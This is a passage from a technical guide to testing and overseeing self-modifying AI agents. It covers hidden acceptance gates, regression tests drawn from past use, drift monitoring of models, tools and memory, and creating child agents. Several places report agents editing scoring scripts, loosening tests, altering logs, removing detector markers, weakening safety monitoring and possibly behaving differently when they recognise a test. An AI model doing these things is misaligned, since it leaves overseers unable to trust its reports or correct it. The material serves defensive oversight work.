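Shah and Kathrotia found that a written check is easy to skip. An optimiser gave their coding agent a rules file that began by forbidding it to finish with untested changes. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, the share of runs that ended without a test rose from 15% to 30%. The increase was only three runs, so the rule may not have made matters worse, but it clearly didn't work. In another version of the harness, a program blocked the agent from finishing until its files compiled and a test passed, and no run ended untested. With a stronger model, one run in 20 ended untested, because the program stops blocking the agent on the last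 permitted turn.

Agents don't seem especially likely to delete tests in ordinary software work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. For changes of equal size, the odds of deleting tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high for agent-supported requests as for human ones, and agent-supported requests were more likely to add tests. But the study covered only requests that reviewers had accepted, and the tests checked a product rather than the agent that edited it.

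Often no test covers the part that changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines, so passing every test gave no evidence about the edit.

Agents sometimes weaken the tests of their own work. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents loosened test conditions, suppressed error codes and edited scoring scripts. Similarly, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers a detector relied on. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

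### When an agent writes its own tests

An agent that can edit both its work and the tests of that work may score well on the tests while doing badly in use. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had seven models write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model read its current program and test results, then rewrote the program and the tests. The researchers separately measured each program under conditions the model never saw, such as a game that sometimes repeats the previous move.

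They call the discrepancy between the two measurements the verifier-deployment gap. If $\pi_t$ is the program after round $t$, $T_t$ is the agent's own tests and $D$ is the conditions of real use, the two measurements are

$$r_t = V_{T_t}(\pi_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_D(\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Score}(\text{Rollout}(\pi_t; D))\right]$$

A gap exists when the score from the agent's tests stays high while the program's average score in use is low, falling or not recovering.

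All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the final programs scored below random play. Six of those 15 are weak evidence because they come from Pong, where random play averages −20.7 and the worst possible score is −21. The other nine are stronger evidence. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on its own tests in all five games, but its program for Seaquest scored zero, compared with 68.4 for random play.

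Some models never found a good program and wrote tests that a poor one could pass. Others found a good program and then made it worse with later edits. In one run of the game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The model's own tests passed nearly 100% of the time throughout.

Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to overwrite strategies that worked, while stronger models are more stable but test themselves under the wrong conditions. The claim about stability is doubtful. With the same number of edits for every model, GPT-5.5's last Breakout program scored 9.5 points below its best. MiniMax-M2.7's last program scored only 2.3 points below its best, largely because that best score was so low.

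Stricter rules for self-written tests didn't close the gap. One rule allowed the agent only to strengthen its tests, and another required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. Under either rule, four of six models ended with lower real scores in Breakout than with no rule. With only three runs per model, the safest conclusion is that the rules didn't help. An agent can satisfy the first rule by making a test harder under conditions that never occur in use.

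There is also a mathematical limit on any gate that relies only on what the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a harmless edit and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

Here $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of each possible set of test results after a harmless edit and after a harmful one. TV is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any observable event. If the two edits would produce the same results, TV is zero and the gate does no better than a coin toss. Another test helps only if harmful edits are more likely than harmless ones to fail it.

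### SEAL, a test the agent cannot see

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but they no longer decide whether an edit takes effect. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. The harness runs the current program and the new one on hidden games that the agent can't inspect or choose.
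3. It averages each program's scores, giving $b$ for the current program and $c$ for the new one.
4. It accepts the new program and tests if $c$ is not clearly lower than $b$. Otherwise it keeps the old program and the old tests.
5. It reports only "accept" or "reject" to the agent.

The exact condition for acceptance is

$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho\,|b|)$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ is a fixed allowance and ρ is a proportional one, so that small chance differences don't block an edit.

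SEAL improved the final Breakout score for all six models tested. Gemini-3-Flash's score rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference of 30.5. In three other games, SEAL did better than no protection in nine of 12 comparisons and tied in two. When the harness also revealed the hidden test's scores, five of the six models did worse in Breakout, which suggests that an agent can adapt to a test it has never seen if it knows its scores on that test.

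Much of SEAL's benefit may come from keeping the old version rather than from the hidden games. With equal numbers of edits, unprotected programs averaged 7.7 in Breakout and SEAL's averaged 15.4. Programs averaged 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests but restored the old version after a failure. SEAL's lead over that gate was larger in the main experiment, which did not equalise the number of edits.

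The hidden games are also only a sample. In one run, SEAL accepted an edit that raised the hidden score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. Because the harness compares each version only with the one before, small losses can add up. Comparing each version with the first approved one as well would catch them.

### Tests made from past behaviour

With SEAL, somebody has to decide what the hidden test contains. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead derives tests from a skill's past use. Its program, SRT, keeps up to 64 records of use for each skill, and a model turns these into eight tests, each with an input, a condition and a label of "critical" or "warning". A program checks the condition where it can, and otherwise a panel of models votes on whether it is met.

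The conditions cover results, steps and past mistakes. For the database playbook, a result condition might be "reports the damaged replica as unhealthy". A step condition might be "compares row counts before declaring recovery". Step conditions catch omissions that may not show in the final answer. A condition based on a past mistake might be "does not restart the primary at 45 seconds of lag".

When an agent proposes an edit, SRT runs the edited skill on all eight inputs and accepts it if every test passes. If the edit fails critical tests that make up more than half the set, SRT keeps the old version. Otherwise, it sends the failures back to the agent, which has up to three attempts to repair the edit against the same tests. An edit that still fails doesn't take effect. A skill that merges two others must pass both sets of tests. If an agent deletes a skill, the remaining skills must still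 pass the deleted skill's tests.

The table shows one of the 12 combinations of benchmark and editing method that Yi and colleagues tried. Replay means rehearsing old tasks, and Capability-Preserving Evolution, proposed by Yu and colleagues, penalizes large changes.

| Safeguard | Loss on old tasks (points) | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 62.4% |
| Replay | 13.1 | 58.5% |
| Capability-Preserving Evolution, weak penalty | 11.2 | 56.6% |
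| Capability-Preserving Evolution, strong penalty | 7.9 | 49.1% |
| SRT | 7.3 | 60.9% |

Across all 12 combinations, SRT raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered accuracy on new ones by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The strong penalty protected old tasks almost as well in this case, but it did so by holding back useful edits along with harmful ones.

Keeping the tests fixed during repairs made a large difference. Of the versions that SRT accepted after a repair, 9% did worse on old tasks. The figure was 13% when a model wrote new tests from the skill's history at each attempt, and 24% when it wrote them with the edited skill in view. Outside the repair loop, the main advantage of fixed tests is that they take less time to run. A complete set of fresh tests for every edit protected old tasks equally well but added 23.1% to the running time instead of 14.0%.

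Tests based on past mistakes were especially valuable. Without them, the loss on old tasks rose from 7.3 points to 11.4. This suggests that such tests could help preserve rules like rule 11, provided the history includes a violation. A company that has never lost data through a badly timed restart has no such mistake on record, so a person must write the test.

Even SRT loses tests, because it rewrites each set every 50 rounds to keep up with changes in how agents use the skill. After the last update, the tests still covered 78% of the behaviours they had protected at the start. Carrying critical tests forward unchanged raised the figure to 91%. Never updating the tests was worse overall, losing 10.6 points on old tasks, because the tests no longer matched current use. The best policy is therefore to add tests as the work changes while keeping the critical old ones.

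### What past behaviour cannot cover

To test SRT, Yi and colleagues planted 300 harmful edits and 300 harmless ones. SRT missed 11% of the harmful edits and blocked 8% of the harmless ones. In a separate trial, it missed 47% of edits that caused irreversible actions, such as sending a message before validating it. Restarting a primary at the wrong moment is also irreversible, so a test of rule 11 needs a simulated database that can lose data.

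SRT doesn't test new skills until the next update, because they have no history. If the database agent saved "Restart the primary to clear replication lag" as a new skill, SRT would admit it immediately.

The history may also be wrong. When the researchers recorded faulty outputs of 60 skills as correct, the resulting tests blocked 31% of the correct fixes. SRT can retire a test when an edit contradicts it but matches a known correct answer. Retiring tests this way cut the share of correct fixes blocked to 8%, while the share of ordinary harmful edits that SRT missed rose only from 11% to 12%.

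The results were less encouraging in a replay of 204 real pull requests from a public collection of skills. Developers later had to repair damage from 23 of them. SRT would have rejected seven of the 23, sent four back for repair and accepted the other 12 unchanged. It would also have rejected nine requests that needed no later repair.

The tests also helped people review edits. Eighteen software-engineering students judged whether edits had preserved old behaviour. They were right 54.8% of the time when they saw only a diff, barely better than guessing, and 84.6% of the time when they also saw SRT's tests and results. The added information also cut their time from a minute and a half to about a minute.

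### EvoGuard, a model that picks the better version

Some agents rewrite a skill after every task, and fully testing each rewrite may take longer than the task did. In *EVOGUARD*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how often such rewrites make a skill worse. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a small model produced 1,137 rewrites, each based on a single attempt. On 100 test tasks for each type of chore, 42.2% of the rewrites scored lower than the version they came from, 50.0% scored higher and the rest tied.

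Part of that 42.2% is noise, because two equally good skills that each succeed half the time will often differ by five points on 100 tasks. Only 7.7% of rewrites lost ten points or more, and 11.3% gained that much.

EvoGuard does its testing in advance. The researchers scored a large pool of skills, formed 24,000 pairs whose success rates differed by at least ten points, and trained a small model to pick the better skill in each pair from the text alone. In use, the model compares the current skill with each well-formed rewrite, and EvoGuard keeps the one the model picks. The choice takes 24 milliseconds and requires no test runs.

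| Benchmark | No skill | Every rewrite accepted | EvoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 36.7% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| ScienceWorld (school experiments) | 10.2% | 9.4% | 15.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.1% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.2% |

Without the training, the small model did about as well on ALFWorld as accepting every change, and it often changed its choice when the two skills swapped places in the prompt. After training, it picked the better of two unfamiliar skills 95.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 86.3% when one skill was a direct rewrite of the other, which is the comparison it has to make in use.

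EvoGuard can't go back to an earlier version or abandon a skill that does more harm than good. On heating tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the largest model succeeded 50.7% of the time with no skill and 33.3% with the skills EvoGuard kept. Accepting every rewrite lowered the success rate to 15.9%.

EvoGuard also protects rule 12 poorly, because it learned from task success alone. The skills it kept averaged about 365 tokens, compared with about 560 when every rewrite took effect. Wang and colleagues infer that it keeps general advice and drops details of individual cases, but the missing text could equally include rarely needed prohibitions. EvoGuard is better suited to choosing among versions that have already passed separate safety tests.

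### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a new version of the database agent passes the damaged-replica test 100 times without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

So at 95% confidence, the agent could still declare a damaged replica healthy about 3% of the time.

Comparing two versions takes more runs. Suppose the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, each version needs

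$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} \approx 196$$

That is about 200 runs per version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A gate that tests each version on 20 tasks will miss many drops of this size.

Running both versions on the same tasks makes better use of each run, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. *SAGE* (2026) counts the tasks that a new version wins and loses against the current one, and keeps the current version unless the improvement is statistically convincing. *EVOMOSKILL* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) runs every task several times and limits the number of tasks that the old version always passed and the new one always fails. Removing this limit lowered scores in all nine test settings, by 6.4 points on average.

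A net score can hide the damage an edit does to existing behaviour. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), a gate rejected edits 383 times after replaying earlier cases. In 211 of those rejections (55%), the edit had reduced the failure it was meant to fix but damaged behaviour the gate was protecting. The gate checked at most two protected cases per round, so it probably missed other conflicts.

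Without a statistical test, an agent can repeatedly mistake luck for progress. *PACE* (2026) reports that agents that accepted any edit with a higher score made 13 to 21 changes per run, and that 72% to 100% of these were not real improvements. When edits had to pass a statistical gate, the agents made fewer than one change per run. The useless changes clearly lowered real accuracy only in the weakest agent. *TAME* (2026) cites work by Hu and Tang in which statistical gates did not beat simple acceptance on final score. A strict gate is still worth having for an inherited playbook, because every needless rewrite could lose a rule.

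Errors also accumulate over a lineage. If a gate wrongly accepts 5% of harmful edits and an agent proposes 50 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

SRT missed 11% of planted harmful edits. At that rate, the chance of missing at least one of 50 harmful edits would be 99.7%. One way to limit this risk is to set an error budget for the whole run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive edit a smaller share of the budget, so the total stays within bounds however many edits follow. If the run has exactly 50 edits, it is simpler to split the budget equally. A 5% budget then allows a 0.1% chance of error per edit, and the chance of at least one error in the run is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9%.

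A smaller error rate requires more runs, but not impossibly many. Suppose a harmful edit makes the agent fail the damaged-replica test 3% of the time, and the gate accepts only versions that never fail. The edit has about a 5% chance of passing 100 runs and a 0.1% chance of passing 227. These figures assume that runs are independent and that the test covers the harm. If no test involves rule 11, more runs won't reveal its loss.

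Approving each edit separately does not protect the whole playbook either. *Self-Healing Harness* found that performance declined as individually approved rules accumulated, so somebody should regularly rerun every test on the complete configuration.

### Rules for keeping tests

**Tests, scoring scripts and logs are best kept where the agent can't write to them.** Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which commercial coding agents could alter or delete their own logs, which would hide a skipped check from a later reviewer. An agent can still propose new tests, but ideally a different model should write them, since SRT worked worst when the same model did the work and wrote the tests.

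An edit should not be able to remove the test that judges it. If one edit changes both the playbook and a test, the harness should judge the new playbook with the old test. If the harness rejects the edit, it should restore both, as SEAL does. Otherwise, a weakened test could stay in place and be used to judge the agent's next edit.

SRT records where each test came from, which version introduced it and which version last passed it. A person should add why the test matters, such as "A replica can show no lag and still be missing rows." Without that reason, someone looking for savings will see only a slow test that has not failed in two years, and may delete it.

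**Retiring a test should require a separate approval.** SRT's automatic retirement makes sense when there is a known correct answer to compare with, but there is none for whether the limit in rule 11 should be 30 seconds or 60. If the administrator wants 60, they should first approve a new test for that limit, along with the reason for replacing the old one, and only then run the harness on the edited playbook. To check that the new test works before relying on it, they should run it on a version of the agent that restarts the primary at 70 seconds, which should fail.

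## Testing behaviour when the files have not changed

The tests in the last section run when somebody proposes an edit. An agent can also start behaving differently when every file hash still matches, because much of what determines its behaviour lies outside the inherited configuration.

### What can change behind matching hashes

A provider can change the model behind a name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models, hourly for more than four months. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only if the shift was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation.

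The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They asked four providers about suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so nobody has confirmed what happened. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor that flagged a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail's staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

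*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both tests used the same general model name rather than a pinned version.

The harness can change too. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Three weeks later it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Users' instruction files and the model available through the API did not change.

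Retrieval can select different memories even though every stored entry is intact. Suppose a harness puts the five most relevant notes into each prompt, and a warning about rule 12 usually ranks fifth. One new note on row counts can push the warning into sixth place, where the model never sees it. Time alone can have the same effect. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework called SSGM that drops a memory when its freshness falls below a threshold:

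$$w = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\text{time since last use}}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

With η at 30 days, κ at 1 and a threshold of 0.1, a note disappears from prompts after 69 days without use, so a warning about an annual task would be gone before the task was next due.

### ProbeID and the tools that drifted

A tool on someone else's server can start returning different results while its description and version number stay the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting such changes by testing the tool's responses. When an operator first approves a tool, a program generates up to 512 valid calls (probes) and stores the responses. Later it repeats a secret selection of those calls and compares the new responses with the stored ones. Before comparing, it removes fields such as timestamps and puts named values into a standard order.

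They tried the method on 59 read-only tools from 16 public MCP servers. They recorded the answers once, then repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. The distance in the table runs from 0 (the same answers) to 1 (complete disagreement).

| Tools | What changed | Distance from the first recording | Counted as drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Weather and air-quality data | 0.23 to 1.00 | Yes |
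| One tool that recommends AWS documentation | Its answers, for an unknown reason | 0.10 after a day, 1.00 from day 55 | Yes |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The wording of error messages, after a reinstallation | 0.80 to 1.00 | Yes |
| Two fault-testing tools | Which error a closed connection produced | 0.50 | No |
| One tool that lists permitted folders | A renamed folder on the researchers' own machine | 1.00 | No |

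Seven tools therefore drifted while the recorded version of every server stayed the same. Some drift is expected, because a weather tool ought to give different answers in a different week. The three reinstalled tools are more informative, because their servers accepted a range of versions of a software library and the reinstallation picked a different one. Chen and colleagues had not saved a full list of installed packages at the start, so they can't say which version was there before. They found no evidence of malice in any of the changes.

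To separate drift from noise, every tool was called three times at the start. If a tool gave identical answers all three times, any later change counted as drift. If its answers varied, only a change larger than that variation counted. After 24 hours, the answers from 12 tools had changed, but only four tools had drifted by this rule. Two of the other changes came from faults in the test setup, and six were within the tools' normal range.

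The researchers could not find the faults by statistics alone. The two fault-testing tools had never returned a proper response, so a change in their errors was not evidence of drift. The folder tool's responses changed only at day 69. Its launch command was unchanged, and the seven tools on the same server that read files and folders still gave their original answers. The researchers then found that renaming a folder had left a link on the path the server used. Had they counted every change as drift, they would have reported ten drifting tools instead of seven.

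### What the gate prevented and what it cost

ProbeID can also act as a gate that blocks a tool whose answers no longer match. It accepts the tool if the average distance over m probes is at most

$$s + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here s is the tool's normal variation and δ is the accepted risk of error, 5%. The square root allows for having tried only some of the possible calls. It is 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512. With one probe it is 1.36, more than the largest possible distance, so the gate accepts anything. This happened in the survey of public tools, where a version of the gate with at most 32 probes would have rejected only three of the seven tools that drifted.

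In a separate experiment, an agent worked on 16 tasks using altered servers that kept the original names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. The researchers repeated each call on the original server to identify the wrong values.

| Gate | Calls with wrong values | Tasks affected | Calls refused | Probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit for similar answers, up to 512 probes | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 | 126,428 |
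| Exact match required, up to 32 probes | 22 | 8 of 16 | 84 | 8,412 |

The gate thus prevented most of the wrong values, but it refused about a hundred calls. The agent scored 100% on the benchmark with and without the gate. That is weak evidence that the refusals did no harm, because the agent also scored 100% when it was using wrong numbers. It even passed a task in which the gate had refused all seven calls to the servers under test.

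Exact matching needed far fewer probes because these tools always give the same answer to the same question, but it works badly on noisy tools. One tool included an unrecognised timestamp in every response, so its normal variation under exact matching was already 1, and the gate accepted every altered version.

The gate refused nothing in 269 checks of unaltered servers. In a later test on 38 tools, however, it refused all 16 honest updates that only reworded error messages. It also accepted many harmful changes that affected only one input in twenty, because a 5% rate of wrong answers is within its allowance of 0.06. A stricter version caught those changes but refused every honest update that altered an answer. Somebody therefore has to review refusals and approve new reference answers, as with a changed hash.

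Like the weather, replication lag keeps changing, so the lag-measuring tool poses the same problem as the weather tools. To check whether the tool has switched from seconds to milliseconds, the administrator needs a test replica with a fixed delay, so that they know the correct reading in advance.

### Recording a behavioural baseline

The same approach works for a whole agent, although its answers vary more than a tool's:

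1. Choose probe tasks for the rules that matter, including those the agent rarely needs, with outcomes that a program can check.
2. Run each task many times on the approved version and record how often the agent does the right thing.
3. Repeat the whole set without changing anything. The difference between the two sets shows the normal spread.
4. Set a threshold outside that spread before looking at any new results.
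5. Repeat the tasks on a schedule, and run the approved version alongside the current one.
6. If a result crosses the threshold, rule out faults in the test and changes in the surroundings before blaming the agent.

The tasks for the database agent could include the damaged replica, a replica that is 45 seconds behind, and a nightly backup that raises lag to 20 seconds. Each run should start from a disposable copy of the agent and its test databases. Otherwise the agent may save a lesson from one probe and use it in the next. Chen and colleagues ran into a simple form of this problem with a counter that increased with every call. Its outputs didn't match its earlier ones until they restarted it before each set of probes.

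Kaplan shows why step 3 is worth the expense. He asked 40 versions of two small models the same questions twice, and the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about three percentage points between the two rounds. A team that had measured only once might have reported that difference as drift. Most of the noise came from the models being tested and very little from the model that graded them, so adding questions improves precision more than finding a better grader.

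A lower threshold for investigating failures catches more changes but causes more false alarms. Suppose the approved agent passes the damaged-replica task 95% of the time, and the administrator runs the task 100 times a week and investigates if more than ten runs fail. If the runs are independent, an unchanged agent would cause a false alarm about once in 87 weeks. An agent whose pass rate had fallen to 85% would trigger an investigation in about 90% of weeks, and an agent whose pass rate had fallen to 90% would trigger one in about 42% of weeks. For rule 11, the threshold should be a single violation, since one badly timed restart can lose data.

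Each type of behaviour needs its own threshold. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven types, while the overall score did not change.

The test settings matter as much as the questions. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice to create drift of a known strength. With reasoning on, the model trained on advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful had a rate of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest only 1.2 points lower than the model trained on good advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points lower. An operator who tests an agent at high reasoning effort and later runs it at low effort to save money has no baseline for the agent in use.

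Frequent checks can be much simpler than the full set of tasks. Tracking first-token probabilities every hour costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway supplied these probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two different next tokens are almost equally likely, so a slight change in the model alters how often each appears. A change detected by either method is a reason to run the full set early.

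Leshin and colleagues' monitor takes 800 short samples every few hours. In tests, it detected changes of model, software and numerical precision at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect that the temperature had dropped from 0.7 to 0.6. After detecting a change, the monitor uses the newest samples as its baseline. This works for logging a provider's changes, but an inherited agent's baseline should change only with approval.

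### Investigating before blaming the agent

An administrator can narrow down the cause by running the approved version alongside the current one. If both now fail a task they used to pass, the cause is probably outside the inherited configuration. The administrator can then give the agent the tool responses recorded with the baseline. If its behaviour returns to normal, a tool has changed. If not, sending the recorded prompt directly to the model helps distinguish a changed model from a changed harness. A log of retrieved memories shows whether the agent was reading different ones.

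If only the current version fails, the cause is more likely one of its own edits, perhaps one that seemed harmless when somebody approved it.

Three changes affected different Claude Code users at different times, which made Anthropic's investigation harder. Together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and at first the company couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation. Its own tests did not reproduce the problem. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions.

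Probes that always start a new session would also have missed this bug. New sessions make results comparable, but a few tasks should resume an old session, because agents do that in real use.

### Measuring drift by the distance between embeddings

Probe tasks take time and money, so a single number computed from the agent's memory is an attractive alternative. Lam and colleagues define drift as

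$$\delta = 1 - \cos\big(E(M_T),\, E(K)\big)$$

Here $M_T$ is the memory after T updates, K is a trusted reference, and E is a model that turns text into an embedding. The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, so identical texts have a drift of 0. In practice, K would be a permanent log of the agent's original observations.

As with the fingerprints for reworded skills, two versions of a rule can have a high similarity even when one reverses the other. An example using word counts, a crude substitute for an embedding, shows why. Rule 11 has ten different words. Deleting "never" reverses the rule but leaves the other nine words, so the cosine similarity between the two versions is 9/√(10 × 9) = 0.95.

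| Later version of rule 11 | Effect on the rule | Drift by word count |
|---|---|---|
| "Restart the primary while replication lag exceeds 30 seconds." | Reversed | 0.05 |
| "Do not restart db-1 when lag is above 30 seconds." | Unchanged | 0.60 |

For the whole 123-word playbook, deleting "never" produces a drift of at most 0.004. A real embedding model would place the paraphrase close to the original, and it might produce a larger drift for the missing word. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, and a single word is likely to affect an embedding less as the text gets longer. Testing the measure on pairs like these before using it would show whether it can tell them apart.

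Lam and colleagues also prove that regularly correcting an agent's memory against the log limits drift. If each update adds at most ε of drift and the agent makes a correction after every N updates, drift stays below roughly Nε however long the agent runs. The proof assumes that the corrections work. It also limits only how far the memory drifts, so a small edit that reverses an instruction, such as deleting "never", would satisfy almost any limit.

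SSGM is a proposal and leaves the experiments to others. It acknowledges that telling drift from a legitimate update, such as a user's new address, is an unsolved problem. Another part of the design, which rejects any update that contradicts a protected set of core facts, suits rule 11 better. A note recommending a restart during high lag should fail this check, however similar its wording is.

### Reducing behaviour to an identity hash

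Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, proposes an "identity hash", a short value that stands for how an agent typically behaves:

$$H(A) = \text{hash}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[B(A)(x)]\big)$$

D is a standard set of questions, and B(A)(x) gives the probabilities of agent A's possible answers to question x. The formula averages these probabilities over the questions and hashes the result. To detect drift, a program runs the questions again, computes a new hash, and counts the bits that differ from the baseline hash.

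An operator can only estimate the true average from a limited number of answers. Suppose an agent gives the approved answer to one question exactly 90% of the time. Two sets of 100 runs would produce the same number of approved answers only about 9% of the time. With ten such questions, the chance that all ten counts match is less than one in ten billion. An exact hash of the counts would therefore raise an alarm at almost every check of an unchanged agent.

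Menon's procedure tolerates up to a set number of differing bits, but the paper doesn't specify the hash. This tolerance makes sense only if similar behaviour produces similar hashes. SHA-256 would not work, because its hashes don't show how large a change was. Storing the ten percentages and comparing each with its normal spread is simpler, and also shows which behaviour changed.

None of this exists in Menon's software yet. The paper proposes a file named IDENTITY_HASH.md, but its example of the file lists values and style markers, such as "honesty" and "concise", and contains no hash.

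### What a finite set of probes can miss

Probes can detect changes only in the situations they test. In the ProbeID agent experiment, nearly all the wrong values that got past the gate came from two tools. One calculated with tables of numbers that the agent had created earlier, but the probes referred to tables that did not exist, so the original and altered servers returned the same error. The other took requests so complicated that the program could generate only seven different probes, none of which tested the altered conversions. Both tools passed at every number of probes, so more probes of the same kind would not have helped.

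Gaps in testing are wider for an agent, because the tests don't include tasks that nobody thought of. An agent might follow rule 11 in every probe with one failing replica but break it when both replicas fail during a backup.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of conversations and coding sessions into tests and real use. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Because the models had been told to look for tests, the result shows that they can recognise one when asked, but doesn't show whether they would then behave differently.

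Evidence on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it mentioned a possible test in its reasoning, compared with 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous request could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, the model identified the test in its reasoning and suggested that refusing might be correct, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

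Experiments that intervene directly also give conflicting results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. But altering a model's internal representation of being tested did shift safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. How often an agent mentions a test is therefore a poor measure of whether the test affected its behaviour.

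Kaplan's own questions scored an average of 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test. The most test-like questions about self-interest showed no less drift than the others, which is mildly reassuring, but he doesn't rule out an effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that took a stricter view and declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested.

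The database administrator can reduce the problem by building probes from real incidents, with ordinary server names and realistic logs, and running them at irregular times. Comparing the results with the agent's real work also helps. If the agent always compares row counts in the probes but does so in only 70% of real recoveries, the recovery logs are the better guide to its behaviour.

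## Creating a child from an approved version and rolling back

A child agent starts with a copy of its parent's files, including any bad lesson the tests missed. Later corrections to the parent don't reach the child, so checking one parent before copying is much easier than finding and repairing several children afterwards.

### How Genesis creates a child

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Code Is the Body*, describe OurArk, a design for personal agents that a person owns and can copy. It divides an agent into a body, private state and an outside language model. The body is a repository, a folder whose saved versions all remain available, and it holds the agent's code, prompts, skills, policies and tests. Private state means memories, credentials, logs and queues of pending work. A separate program called Genesis creates the child:

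$$\text{descend}(B, m) \to (B_d, S_d)$$

$B$ is the parent's body, and $m$ is the mission a person chooses for the child. Creating the child produces its body, $B_d$, and its new private state, $S_d$. The parent's private state is not an input, so nothing in it reaches the child unless somebody has already put it in the parent's body.

Genesis works in six steps. The last column lists what the database administrator would still have to do to apply the safeguards from earlier sections.

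| Step | What Genesis does | What the administrator should add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the parent | Checks that the parent has no unsaved changes and records the exact version | Check that this version matches the signed manifest |
| 2. Copy and adapt | Copies the declared files and replaces the parent's name and software paths | Read a diff between parent and child |
| 3. Write the identity | Records the child's name, mission, generation and parent version | Check that the mission doesn't conflict with the playbook |
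| 4. Separate the child | Sets up an independent repository | Store the tests and manifest where the child can't write |
| 5. Run the inherited tests | Rejects the child if a test fails or the run leaves changed files behind | Test the child's behaviour with a live model |
| 6. Record the birth | Saves the child's first version only if the tests pass, then records its identifier in a second save | Sign a manifest for the child |

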